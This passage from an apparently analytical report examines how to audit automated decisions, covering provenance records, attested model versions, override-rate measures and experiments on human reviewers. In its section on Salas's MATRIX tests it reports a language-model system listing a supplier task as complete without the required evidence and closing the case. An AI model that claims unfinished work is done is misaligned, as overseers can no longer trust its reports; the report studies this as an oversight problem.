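Their paper proposes the approach without testing it, but identifies several practical difficulties, including how to capture the links. Developers can build the recording into each application, which keeps the records relevant but misses anything the developers did not anticipate. The operating system can instead record every flow of data between programs, which is less likely to miss a link but produces very large records that are hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need a combination of the two. They also note that technical capture may not record an employee's intentions or thoughts at all. An office would have to ask the official what he considered, which brings back the problem of the typed reason.

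Organisations also usually lose sight of data once it leaves their own systems. In the SCHUFA case, a provenance graph kept by the bank would have traced the decision to the score but no further, because the agency treated the factors and weights as trade secrets. Banks have separate duties to trace their own risk data, but these do not give them access to another company's model. Singh and colleagues also point out that the people who keep provenance records may face serious consequences for what the records reveal. They may equally want good records to show that they did nothing wrong. An auditor cannot tell in advance which motive is stronger.

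### Three measures of provenance

The simplest measure an auditor can calculate from these queries is the share of decisions with an unbroken chain. The auditor first lists where each chain must end. For the unemployment claim, every input must lead to a dated copy from a named source, the score to a model version, the threshold to an approved rule set, and the final decision to an official with authority to make it. Without a fixed list, an office could improve its figure by recording less, since a chain that stops at "contributions database" has fewer links to break.

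The denominator should be all decisions, as it is for audit trail coverage. If the office made 10,000 decisions, has records for 9,100 and can trace 8,000 of them completely, the share is 80%. Dividing by only the recorded decisions would overstate it at 88%. Small gaps add up along a chain, as they do across the fields of a record.

An unbroken chain may still contain a wrong link or omit an input that nobody recorded. The auditor can test for this with a planted data fault. He creates 200 test decisions that use a certain income file, working in a copy of the system so that no claimant is affected. Some of these decisions get the income figure by unusual routes, such as a spreadsheet or a telephone note. He then tells the office that the file is wrong and asks for a list of affected decisions.

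Suppose the list has 190 entries and 170 of them are among the auditor's 200 affected decisions. The office found 170/200 = 85% of the affected decisions. The other 20 entries are false alarms, so about 89% of the list is correct. The auditor needs both figures, since an office could find every affected decision by listing all the decisions it ever made. The 30 decisions the office missed are the most useful result, because if all of them went through the spreadsheet, the office knows which link to repair.

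The remaining measure is the time from the report of the fault to a checked list of affected decisions. A computer may trace the links in seconds while the office waits three weeks for another agency's records, so the time should be measured until the list is usable. This figure means little without the share of affected decisions found, because the office can finish sooner by searching less.

### Generating an explanation for a loan applicant

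People who receive decisions are unlikely to read a provenance graph. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes work with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to turn these graphs into short answers. Over three months, the researchers built a demonstrator around a fictitious lender. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The system approves applications at or below 20%, rejects those above 50% and refers the rest to a loan officer.

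In one example, application 48, the model used the application form, a credit history and a FICO score (a common American credit score) to estimate a 35% chance of non-payment, and it recommended approval. Because the estimate fell in the middle band, the application went to review, and the final decision was a rejection attributed to officer 112. The graph shows that the review used the recommendation and the same three inputs. It also shows that the rejection was an override, as this report uses the term, but nothing in the published example explains why the officer disagreed.

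The software answers a question by extracting the relevant part of the graph with a query and inserting the details into a prepared sentence. For example, an applicant who asks whether the decision was purely automated may read that a credit officer reviewed the recommendation using the application, the credit history and the score. The team identified thirteen types of question that matter under the GDPR, and the demonstrator answers eight. It leaves out questions about fairness and bias, for which the team found no agreed definitions, and questions about management processes outside the software.

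The demonstrator also shows that a label such as "human decision" proves little. The team simulated the human decisions to keep the demonstration simple, so officer 112 did not exist, but the graph still marks the result as a human decision. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a real lender's system would produce the same sentence whether the officer studied the file or clicked immediately. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to determine from provenance whether human involvement was meaningful, which is the question Article 22 raises.

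Similarly, they say their records can show that the software passed a piece of data to the model, which they call "syntactic usage", but not whether that data affected the result. The model remains a black box in the graph. They also did not test whether applicants understood the explanations. Their follow-on project extended the approach to new settings, and the University of Southampton's *PLEAD* (2021) describes pilots for credit applications and the allocation of school places. Open Provenance's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions* offers online versions of the loan, credit card and school scenarios.

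### Documents a language model found and documents that governed

Language models add a new kind of uncertainty about sources. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to the model before it writes an answer. Suppose an assistant for benefit officials retrieves the current contribution rules, a draft amendment and a waiver that expired last year. A log that lists all three as sources accurately records the search, but only the current rules govern the claim.

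Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, defines the distinction using sets. Let G be the records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case, and let C be the records the system cites as governing its action. The citations are sound if C ⊆ G, meaning that every cited record governs the case. Where every governing record is needed to justify the decision, the citations are complete if G ⊆ C. If the assistant reaches the right answer but cites both the current rules and the expired waiver, its citations are complete but unsound.

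Salas calls this decision provenance, using the term more narrowly than Singh and colleagues do. He adds two requirements. Execution provenance links each task to independent evidence that someone or something completed it, so an agent's statement that it sent a notice is not enough. Change provenance records which decisions and tasks depend on a rule or fact that has since changed, which supports the forward query. His software, MATRIX, surrounds a language model with a store of these links and checks them with fixed rules.

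One test of decision provenance used five invented scenarios and a collection of 13 records, some of them drafts, expired waivers or policies from other fields. A small language model, Phi-4, handled each scenario three times, for 15 runs. An ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system chose the expected action in all 15, but in six runs it cited records that did not govern the decision. One version of MATRIX, which searched for documents only when the model signalled that a case needed it, also chose the expected action every time and cited no such records. Another version, which searched in every case, cited an irrelevant exception in two runs.

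The result shows that a correct action can have the wrong sources, but is weak evidence about how often this happens. The six errors came from only two scenarios, each repeated three times. One was a harmless request to change a visual theme, for which the best version of MATRIX did not search and so could not cite a wrong source. MATRIX also made more calls to the model, and Salas accepts that a RAG system with a separate citation check might close the gap.

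His test of execution provenance used the paperwork for taking on a new supplier. The model's output listed six tasks as complete, but one, a privacy agreement, lacked the required evidence. The ordinary system closed the case in all three runs, even though the model had reviewed its own plan beforehand. MATRIX kept the task open. In a follow-up test, it requested the missing evidence and closed the case once a valid document arrived.

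To test change provenance, Salas changed a privacy policy after the six tasks were finished. MATRIX followed the recorded links and repeated only the affected task, while the comparison system, which had no such links, safely repeated all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18, and both ended up to date. The test supplied the change and the links in advance, so it shows that the software can follow recorded links correctly. A planted fault would also show whether any links were missing.

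Software can apply a completeness rule without error and still be useless if the rule does not fit the cases. Salas wrote rules for deciding whether a set of documents was complete enough for a decision, then applied them to 30 new sets that separate AI agents had prepared without seeing the rules. AI reviewers judged 23 sets incomplete and seven complete. The rules blocked all 30, so they did no better than a program that blocks everything. After a repair, the rules admitted only three of 20 complete sets in a second trial on a different collection.

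### Proving which model ran

The entry "score model 3.2" in a provenance record is normally a claim by the organisation that runs the software, and it could be wrong if, for example, a technician loaded version 3.1 by mistake. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check such claims when a public agency uses a language model to score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but applicants want evidence that it used the approved versions.

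His design relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Before scoring begins, in a procedure called remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the software, model, rubric and prompt template and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. An outside verifier compares the hash with a reference manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency signed and published when it adopted the policy.

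Each proposal then gets a signed, timestamped bundle containing the evaluation and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and the output. An auditor with the bundle and the manifest makes five checks:

1. The signature leads back to genuine hardware.
2. The model, rubric and prompt match the approved versions.
3. Nobody has changed the output since the model produced it.
4. The evaluated file is the one the applicant submitted.
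5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates any dispute.

A human panel makes the funding decision, which the agency records separately from the bundles. The bundles are therefore strong evidence about the recommendations, but they provide no evidence about the panel's review, because they would be the same if the panel adopted every score without discussion.

Bicakci presents a design but no working system or measurements, and he says an agency should measure how much extra computation it requires before relying on it. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the manifest, because the agency would then define what counts as the correct model. He prefers an independent custodian. For a simple benefit score, it may be easier for an auditor who is allowed to see the formula to recalculate the score from the stored inputs. Attestation is more useful where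 the model is secret or too large to rerun conveniently.

### When the chain leads to a false or unlawful source

A decision can be wrong even when every link in its provenance record is correct. In the unemployment claim, the extract accurately copied a database that lacked one employer's filing, and attestation would have confirmed only that the right model processed the extract. Bicakci likewise notes that attestation would show only that a flawed rubric was applied consistently, and Salas warns that his software preserves a wrong judgment as faithfully as a right one.

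To find false data, someone has to compare the source with evidence from outside the chain, such as payslips or a call to the employer. Provenance reduces the work by identifying which source to check. The provenance graph doesn't help an official correct the error if they have no time to make the call.

To find an unlawful rule, someone has to read it and compare it with the law. Suppose a court decides that the law does not allow the office to require twelve months of contributions from people who were on parental leave. The graph would have shown every refusal correctly following rule set 7, so an auditor who checked only the links would have passed them all. Getting access to a rule may itself require a fight, as in the Spanish dispute over the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks eligibility for an electricity discount. Once the court has ruled, the office can run a forward query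 from rule set 7 to find the people it wrongly refused, including those who never appealed.

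## Override rates and what they can show

The override rate measures how often officials disagree with the software. An office can have a complete record of every case even if its officials never disagree. The rate is easy to calculate if the office stores each recommendation with the final decision, but *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, notes that production systems often don't record the link between the software's output and what a person later did.

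### How one office can report 3% or 25%

Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations on benefit claims in a month. In 2,500 of these cases the law fixes the outcome, so officials cannot depart from the recommendation. Officials open 3,000 of the remaining 7,500 recommendations, and the other 4,500 take effect automatically after two days. Officials reverse 300 recommendations in all.

That is 3% of all recommendations, 4% of those the officials could have changed, and 10% of those they opened. Only the 4% figure follows the definition given earlier. The 10% figure would look respectable even if officials opened hardly any files. An office can avoid this problem by also publishing the share of changeable cases that officials opened. Here that share is 40%, and 10% of 40% gives the 4% figure. Skip rates in British electricity balancing similarly depend on which cheaper units count as available.

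Counting partial changes as overrides widens the range. Suppose the officials also alter the amount in 200 of the claims they open, pass 150 to a senior colleague and put 100 on hold until a document arrives. If the office counts the altered amounts as overrides, the rate rises from 4% to 6.7%. If it also counts the referrals and holds, the rate is 10%. An office could divide all 750 cases by the 3,000 opened files and report 25% to seem vigilant, or report 3% to make its software seem accurate.

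Published definitions of an override also vary. A guide for recruiters, 4Spot Consulting's *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* (2026), counts recommendations that a recruiter reversed or "meaningfully modified". *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for house-hunting websites, counts a user adjusting a search filter. A benefit office should count a changed amount as an override if it alters what the claimant receives by more than rounding. The office should list cases that are on hold or with a senior colleague separately until someone decides them.

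The office should compare the final decision with the software's first recommendation. Suppose an official finds the missing payslips, corrects the contributions record and runs the score again. The software now recommends a grant, and he confirms it. A count based on the latest recommendation would record agreement, even though his review changed the outcome.

### Two teams with the same override rate

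Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override) and *f* the false override rate (the share of correct recommendations that they override). The override rate *O* is then

O = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Suppose reviewers can change any of 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 800 are wrong (e = 8%). Team A overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones. That makes 664 overrides, of which 480 correct an error and 184 create one. Team B also overrides 664 recommendations but picks them at random, so only about 8% of its overrides, or 53, correct an error.

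| | No review | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 664 | 664 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 480 | about 53 |
| Errors created | 0 | 184 | about 611 |
| Wrong decisions left | 800 | 504 | about 1,358 |
| Override precision | – | 72% | 8% |

Both teams have an override rate of 6.64%, but Team A removes more than a third of the errors, while Team B makes the results much worse than they would have been without review. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, reviewers who can't tell good recommendations from bad will on average never do better than software that is right more than half the time. Its formulas also show that 664 overrides could leave anywhere from 136 wrong decisions, if every override corrected an error, to 1,464, if every override created one.

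Reviewers can agree with software at similar rates but benefit from it very differently. Campagner et al. (2026) compared areas of medical diagnosis and found agreement of up to 81%, but the software's influence on decision quality varied considerably between the four areas.

To see when review helps, compare the share of wrong decisions before and after it. Without review the share is e. With review it is e(1 − c), the errors that reviewers missed, plus (1 − e)f, the errors they created. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

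e·c > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the share of cases with a correct override, and the right side is the share with a mistaken one. Override precision is the share of overrides that are correct, e·c/O, so the condition requires override precision above one half. This assumes that all errors are equally serious and ignores the time spent reviewing. At eight minutes per case, Team A would spend about 1,330 hours to prevent 296 wrong decisions, or four and a half hours for each.

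The calculation also works only for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. An official who sees that a payment of €900 is wrong may replace it with another wrong amount. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answering a set of difficult questions gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time after rejecting a wrong suggestion.

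### Errors that nobody sees

An office can read the override rate from its records, but to calculate the error rate, the catch rate or the false override rate it has to know which recommendations were wrong. Often it finds out only for some cases, and the decision itself determines which ones. A lender, for example, sees whether someone repays only if it grants the loan:

| Software recommends | Loan officer decides | What the lender later learns |
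|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repays |
| Approve | Refuse (override) | Nothing |
| Refuse | Approve (override) | Whether the borrower repays |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

Suppose officers approve 100 applicants whom the software would have refused, and 85 of them repay. If an override counts as correct when the applicant repays, the precision of these overrides is 85%. But the lender can't calculate the catch rate, because it never learns how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can't assume that 85% of them would have, since the officers presumably approved the most promising ones. It also can't tell whether an officer who refuses applicants the software would have approved is prudent or too cautious, because those applicants never receive a loan that they could repay or default on.

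Repayment is an imperfect test of a lending decision, because a sensible loan with a 10% chance of default may still fail. Entitlement to a benefit, by contrast, has a legal answer that an expert can work out from the file, but a benefit office can miss wrongful payments as well as wrongful refusals that nobody appeals. If it investigates only some of the claims that software flags for fraud, its records won't distinguish a real fraud that an official approved from a false alarm.

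The remedy is to have independent experts re-decide a random sample of cases, including those in which the official agreed with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements. Reviewing only the overrides would give a good estimate of how often they were correct, but it would miss every software error that officials accepted.

The sample has to be fairly large. Team A confirmed 9,336 recommendations, of which 320 were wrong, so experts who re-examined 300 of them would find about ten errors. Even if they already knew that 480 overrides were correct, they could conclude only that the catch rate was between about 45% and 75%, allowing for chance. An office can also plant errors for reviewers to find, which avoids the problem of unknown outcomes because the office already knows those items are wrong. Kovrr, a software vendor, observes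 that organisations usually measure how many items people reviewed and how quickly, which doesn't show how many errors they found.

### What a low or high rate can mean

A low override rate may mean that officials approve recommendations without checking them, or that the software makes few mistakes. Consider two offices with 10,000 cases each. In the first, 100 of the software's recommendations are wrong, officials catch 90 of them, and they mistakenly override ten correct ones. In the second, 1,000 are wrong, officials again catch 90, and they mistakenly override nine correct ones. The override rate is about 1% in both offices, but the first is left with 20 wrong decisions and the second with 919.

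ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* treats an override rate consistently below 5% as possible rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected, but adds that the software may be accurate. Kovrr suggests reading the rate together with the time spent on each case, and takes a near-zero rate with very short reviews as a sign that reviewers detect few errors. The two measures together are better evidence than the rate alone, but an office with easy cases could also have a near-zero rate and very short reviews.

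An override rate is much more informative when the error rate has also been measured. Each override can correct at most one error, so the share of errors that reviewers catch can't exceed O/e, the override rate divided by the error rate. If an expert sample shows that 8% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override only 1%, they catch at most one error in eight, even if every override is correct. An auditor can calculate this limit without knowing how the reviewers work.

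High override rates are just as ambiguous, because the software may be poor or the reviewers may distrust good recommendations. The software's error rate limits how many of the overrides can be correct. If reviewers override 20% of recommendations and only 8% of all recommendations are wrong, at least 12% of all cases must be mistaken overrides, which means reviewers reject at least 13% of the correct recommendations.

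The dispute over high override rates is most developed in medicine. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of computer alerts about medication. The usual interpretation is that the alerts are too frequent or too imprecise. The paper argues instead that each override is valuable information, because an expert who knows the patient has looked at the recommendation and preferred something else. It proposes using these choices to train better systems.

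That argument assumes the clinician weighed the alert. A clinician who dismisses the fortieth alert of the day without reading it leaves the same record, and software trained on such records would learn to reproduce the habit. Even a considered override shows only what the clinician preferred. We need the patient's outcome to judge whether the override was better for them, and the paper notes that outcomes are observable in medicine.

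### Testing the "healthy ranges"

Several companies publish fixed ranges for override rates. 4Spot Consulting describes 10% to 30% as healthy for most recruiting tools, treats a rate below 10% as a sign that recruiters accept recommendations without genuine review, and says a model overridden more than 40% of the time needs significant retraining or replacement. Censinet, which writes about software in healthcare, lists rates under 5% in complex tasks as an indicator of automation bias. Board of Innovation's *The agentic enterprise* calls a checkpoint "confirmation theater" if people approve 95% or more of what passes through it, and advises removing it or checking only a sample.

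The identity gives a simple test of these numbers. Perfect reviewers override every wrong recommendation and no correct one, so their override rate equals the software's error rate. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, review always lowers accuracy when the override rate is more than twice the error rate. If 800 recommendations are wrong and reviewers make 1,600 overrides, they can at best correct 800 errors and create 800 new ones, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

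| Recommendations that are wrong | Override rate of perfect reviewers | Rate above which review must do harm | Perfect reviewers according to 4Spot's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | No genuine review |
| 8% | 8% | 16% | No genuine review |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | Healthy |
| 45% | 45% | 90% | Model needs retraining |

If fewer than 5% of recommendations are wrong, overriding at any rate in the "healthy" range of 10% to 30% makes the results worse. If 20% are wrong, reviewers who overrode a random fifth of cases would stay within that range while raising the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 3,200 in every 10,000. The verdict on the 45% model is reasonable because the model is bad.

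Board of Innovation's rule has the same problem. Suppose software is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers correct every error. They approve 96% of its output, so the rule would remove the checkpoint or reduce it to a sample. Most or all of the 400 errors in every 10,000 cases would then get through. Board of Innovation also asks how serious a mistake would be, which might lead users to keep the checkpoint where errors do serious harm. 4Spot Consulting likewise says that the right range depends on the tool, the type of role and the maturity of the model, but it gives no data to support its starting range.

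A fixed minimum override rate could also change how people work. Suppose managers told Team A to reach 10%, and the team met the target by overriding another 336 cases, picked at random from those it had confirmed. It would correct about 12 more errors and introduce about 324 new ones. That would leave 817 wrong decisions, slightly more than with no review.

An office can calculate its own expected override rate by estimating the error rate from an expert sample and choosing the catch rate and false override rate it considers acceptable. If these rates are 8%, 60% and 2% respectively, the expected override rate is 6.6%. A large departure from that figure would be a reason to draw a new sample. The office would have to repeat the calculation whenever the software or the mix of cases changes.

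### Breaking the rate down

A team's average override rate can hide large differences between reviewers. 4Spot Consulting gives the example of a team with a rate of 20% that includes one recruiter at 0% and another at 65%. Kovrr recommends looking at variation between reviewers and at changes over time. Comparing reviewers is fair only if they get similar cases, which an office can ensure by assigning cases at random. Each reviewer also needs enough cases, because an official whose long-run rate is 6.64% will quite often make as few as two or as many as 12 overrides in 100 cases.

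The direction of overrides matters because the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit does three times as much harm as wrongly paying it. An official who turns a refusal into a grant prevents three units of harm if he is right and causes one if he is wrong, so these overrides do more good than harm on average if precision is above one quarter. When he turns a grant into a refusal, the harms are reversed and precision has to exceed three quarters. If Team A's 72% applied in both directions, its reversals of refusals would do much more good than harm, but its reversals of grants would do slightly more harm than good.

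Equal override rates for different groups of claimants don't prove equal treatment. Suppose officials override 6% of recommendations for people born in the country and 6% for migrants, but the software is wrong in 6% of the first group's cases and 18% of the second's, perhaps because foreign work records are harder to match. The officials could be correcting every error in the first group's cases but at most a third of those in the second's. The office therefore needs the software's error rate for each group as well as the override rate.

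A falling override rate over several months may mean that officials have stopped checking or that the software has improved. The model version in the provenance record can help distinguish between these explanations. A sudden drop on the day of an update suggests that the software changed, while a slow decline under the same version suggests that the officials or the cases changed. The rate can also rise over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier habits.

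### Refining a draft or replacing the decision

Override rates are harder to define when the software writes text. An official who receives a drafted refusal letter will probably change a few words even if he agrees with the refusal. The rate approaches 100% if every edit counts as an override, and it may be close to zero if only a complete rejection counts.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording such edits. CHAP is a draft protocol for workplaces where people and AI agents share tasks. Each override record should contain the original draft, the exact changes, the reviewer, the reason and the time. An optional entry called "intent_preserved" records whether the reviewer reworded the same decision or substituted a different one. CHAP logs approvals, rejections, abstentions and escalations as separate events, so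 an official who declines to decide is not confused with one who ran out of time.

The two kinds of edit call for different remedies. If officials mostly refine the letters, the software's decisions are right but badly worded, so the office might improve the instructions or templates. If they mostly substitute another decision, the problem is the software's decisions themselves. Only substitutions count as overrides in the identity, because making a refusal more polite doesn't change the decision.

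The boundary is not always clear, even in the proposal's own example. A reviewer edits an agent's reply to a customer with a damaged order, making the tone warmer and adding that he has requested a goodwill credit. The record marks the intent as preserved, although the customer now expects money that the draft did not mention. A benefit official who adds a missing appeal deadline to a refusal letter also leaves the decision unchanged, but the addition could determine whether the claimant gets a hearing. CHAP lets each organisation decide what the entry means, so their figures may not be comparable. An office could reduce the problem by listing in advance which changes count as substantive, such as changes to the outcome, amount, legal reason or right of appeal.

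Shahid and colleagues warn that override records are not necessarily correct, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. Yet their sample rule for giving an agent more independence requires the agent's override rate to stay below a maximum, which a team could easily achieve by approving everything. The rule also requires human approval, no critical incidents and no policy violations, but careless reviewers might miss an incident too.

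### Whether the reviewer would have decided differently

An override rate, like a provenance record, can't show whether an official deferred to the software or reached the same answer independently. To find out, researchers ask people to decide before seeing the software's recommendation, then let them revise their decision.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of reliance on software, which can differ widely. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the software's recommendation. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the software's answer. Suppose an official initially agrees with 850 of 1,000 recommendations, then switches to the software's answer in 90 of the 150 disagreements. His final decisions match the software in 94% of cases, so his override rate is 6%, but he switched in 60% of the cases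 where he first disagreed.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, go a step further and ask whether the person was right to switch. They leave out the cases where the first judgment and the advice agree, and calculate two figures from the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person adopts correct advice after a wrong first judgment.
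- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps a correct first judgment despite wrong advice.

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice participants received was wrong. When the advice came without explanations, participants adopted correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%. An overall override rate would have combined these two results.

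The second figure also helps explain a low catch rate. Suppose officials, working alone, would reach the right answer in 70% of the cases where the software is wrong, and would keep that answer 80% of the time after seeing the recommendation. They would then catch about 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of the software's errors. Training might raise the 70%, but the 80% depends more on whether officials feel able to disagree.

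Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the software when it disagrees with their own judgment. They compare this with the same probability for an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information perfectly. They object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct, because a person can sensibly follow advice that is usually right and be unlucky.

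Suppose an official and the software disagree on 100 claims. In the 50 claims with payslips attached, the official's first judgment is right 40 times. In the 50 without payslips, the software is right 45 times. Always following the software would give 55 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker would follow the official when there are payslips and the software when there are none, making 85 correct decisions.

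Now suppose the official follows the software in 70 of the 100 cases, 35 with payslips and 35 without. On average he gets 52 right, 33 fewer than the ideal. If he had followed it equally often but chosen the cases well, he would have got 73 right. He therefore loses 12 correct decisions by following the software too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 21 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Giving him accurate figures on the software's performance might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, he would also need a reason to look at the payslips or a screen that displayed them prominently.

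Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, identifies three main approaches and finds limited research on whether they are valid across different kinds of work. All the calculations above also require the official's judgment before seeing the recommendation, which few offices record. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may stick to their first answer. Asking for a first judgment in every case would also take up much of the time the software saves. An office could instead ask for one in a small random sample of claims and show the recommendation only after the official has answered.

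## What studies of reviewers have found

Researchers can study reviewers under conditions that most offices lack. In an experiment, they can give people tasks with known answers and compare those who see a recommendation with those who don't. In courts, they can use random case assignment to estimate what would have happened without the software or under a different judge. These studies show that people often override software, but many are poor at choosing when to do so.

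### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops a discriminatory model from producing discriminatory decisions.

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a stand-in for job performance. To simulate repaying a loan, each also received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then decided how many to return to the lender. On average they returned 108 units.

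The researchers then trained random forests, machine-learning models that combine many decision trees, to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models, which also used gender and nationality, gave much higher scores to men than to women and somewhat higher scores to Germans than to Italians. The generic models were right about 92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%. Both figures may be too high because the team did not set aside applicants for a final test. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

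In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals were each shown 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. 460 participants worked without AI, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model, and 477 saw recommendations from a generic model. HR professionals were paid for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had completed, and bankers were paid the amount that one of theirs had sent back. The screen showed six characteristics of each applicant, a plus or minus grade for each characteristic, and an overall grade, so participants with a generic model could see that it graded "male" above "female". The researchers also warned these participants that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

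The participants followed the fair and generic models equally often. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, participants chose the recommended one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following their model, whether it was fair or generic. Because they followed it so little, they earned no more than the group without AI.

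An override rate of 45% is well outside the range that 4Spot Consulting calls "healthy," but here the problem was the overrides rather than the model, at least judging by the money earned.

The type of model did affect whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With a generic model, participants favoured men over women and Germans over Italians.

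### Why frequent overrides did not remove the bias

People who rejected nearly half of a model's recommendations still absorbed its bias, and a simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose reviewers see 100 pairs, each with a man and a woman who are equally good, and would choose men and women equally often without the model. The model recommends the man in 80 pairs and the woman in 20, and the reviewers follow 55% of its recommendations, whether it favours the man or the woman. They choose the man in 44 of the 80 pairs and in 9 of the 20, or 53 times in all, so they favour men despite overriding 45 recommendations.

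The overrides reduced the bias, since reviewers who always followed the model would have chosen 80 men. But overriding at random weakens the useful information about who will perform well as much as it weakens the bias. To remove the bias and keep the information, reviewers would have to override mainly the recommendations that rest on gender. The participants could have used the grades on the screen to do this, but they didn't follow the generic model any less than the fair one.

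Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest some reasons. They saw themselves as representing their employer and said they would put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. Many thought they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than software could, but they could not do so in the experiment because they saw only the six characteristics on the screen.

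The experiment's tasks, adding up numbers and sending back experimental money, also bear little resemblance to doing a job or repaying a mortgage. Participants had only a few euros at stake, no manager and no applicant who could appeal. A loan officer who had to explain each override to a supervisor might follow a model much more often than 55% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often professionals override software at work, but much stronger evidence that people who can override a biased model will not necessarily use that power to counter the bias, even when warned about it.

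EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends setting clear guidelines on when to override and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Both measures would address complaints from the interviews, but the experiment tested neither.

### Accepting advice that fits one's own views

Reviewers may also accept the recommendations that fit what they already believe and reject the others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in their work on public-sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this work among several studies that they interpret as showing that people rely on AI more when it supports their existing beliefs.

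An ordinary override rate can conceal selective adherence. Suppose software recommends granting 100 claims from migrants and 100 equally sound claims from people born in the country. An official who distrusts foreign work records overrides the recommendation for 18 migrants and two people born in the country. His overall rate is 10%, which a manager might take as a sign of diligence. To detect this pattern, researchers can give officials copies of the same file with the same recommendation, changing only the claimant's apparent origin, so that the merits of the case can't explain any difference in overrides.

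The Joint Research Centre looked for something similar by asking participants about their preferences before they chose. 51% preferred male applicants and 60% preferred Germans, although Italians tended to favour Italians. Participants rated gender the least important characteristic. Stated preferences predicted choices equally well with a fair model, a generic model or no AI. The researchers had worried that a biased reviewer might use a fair model as a neutral baseline and then discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

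That result fits poorly with their conclusion that participants overrode the fair model to favour the candidates they preferred and followed the generic model more when it agreed with them. If preferences mattered just as much without any AI, the simpler explanation is that people brought their preferences to the task and the recommendation made little difference to them.

### Showing people the model's reasons

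Many designers hope explanations will help reviewers identify the recommendations they should override. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested this with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for accuracy.

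Two simple statistical models gave identical recommendations, but one relied on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other relied on words associated with gender, including "husband" and "engineering". One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw only the recommendation.

People who saw the gendered words thought the model less fair and overrode it most often. But they were no more accurate than the others, because neither type of explanation helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The choice of biographies shows how overrides can rise without any change in accuracy. In 12 of the 14, the recommendation matched a gender stereotype, and it was wrong in exactly half of those:

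| Person described | Number | Recommendation | Effect of overriding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman teacher | 3 | Teacher (right) | Creates an error |
| Woman professor | 3 | Teacher (wrong) | Corrects an error |
| Man teacher | 3 | Professor (wrong) | Corrects an error |
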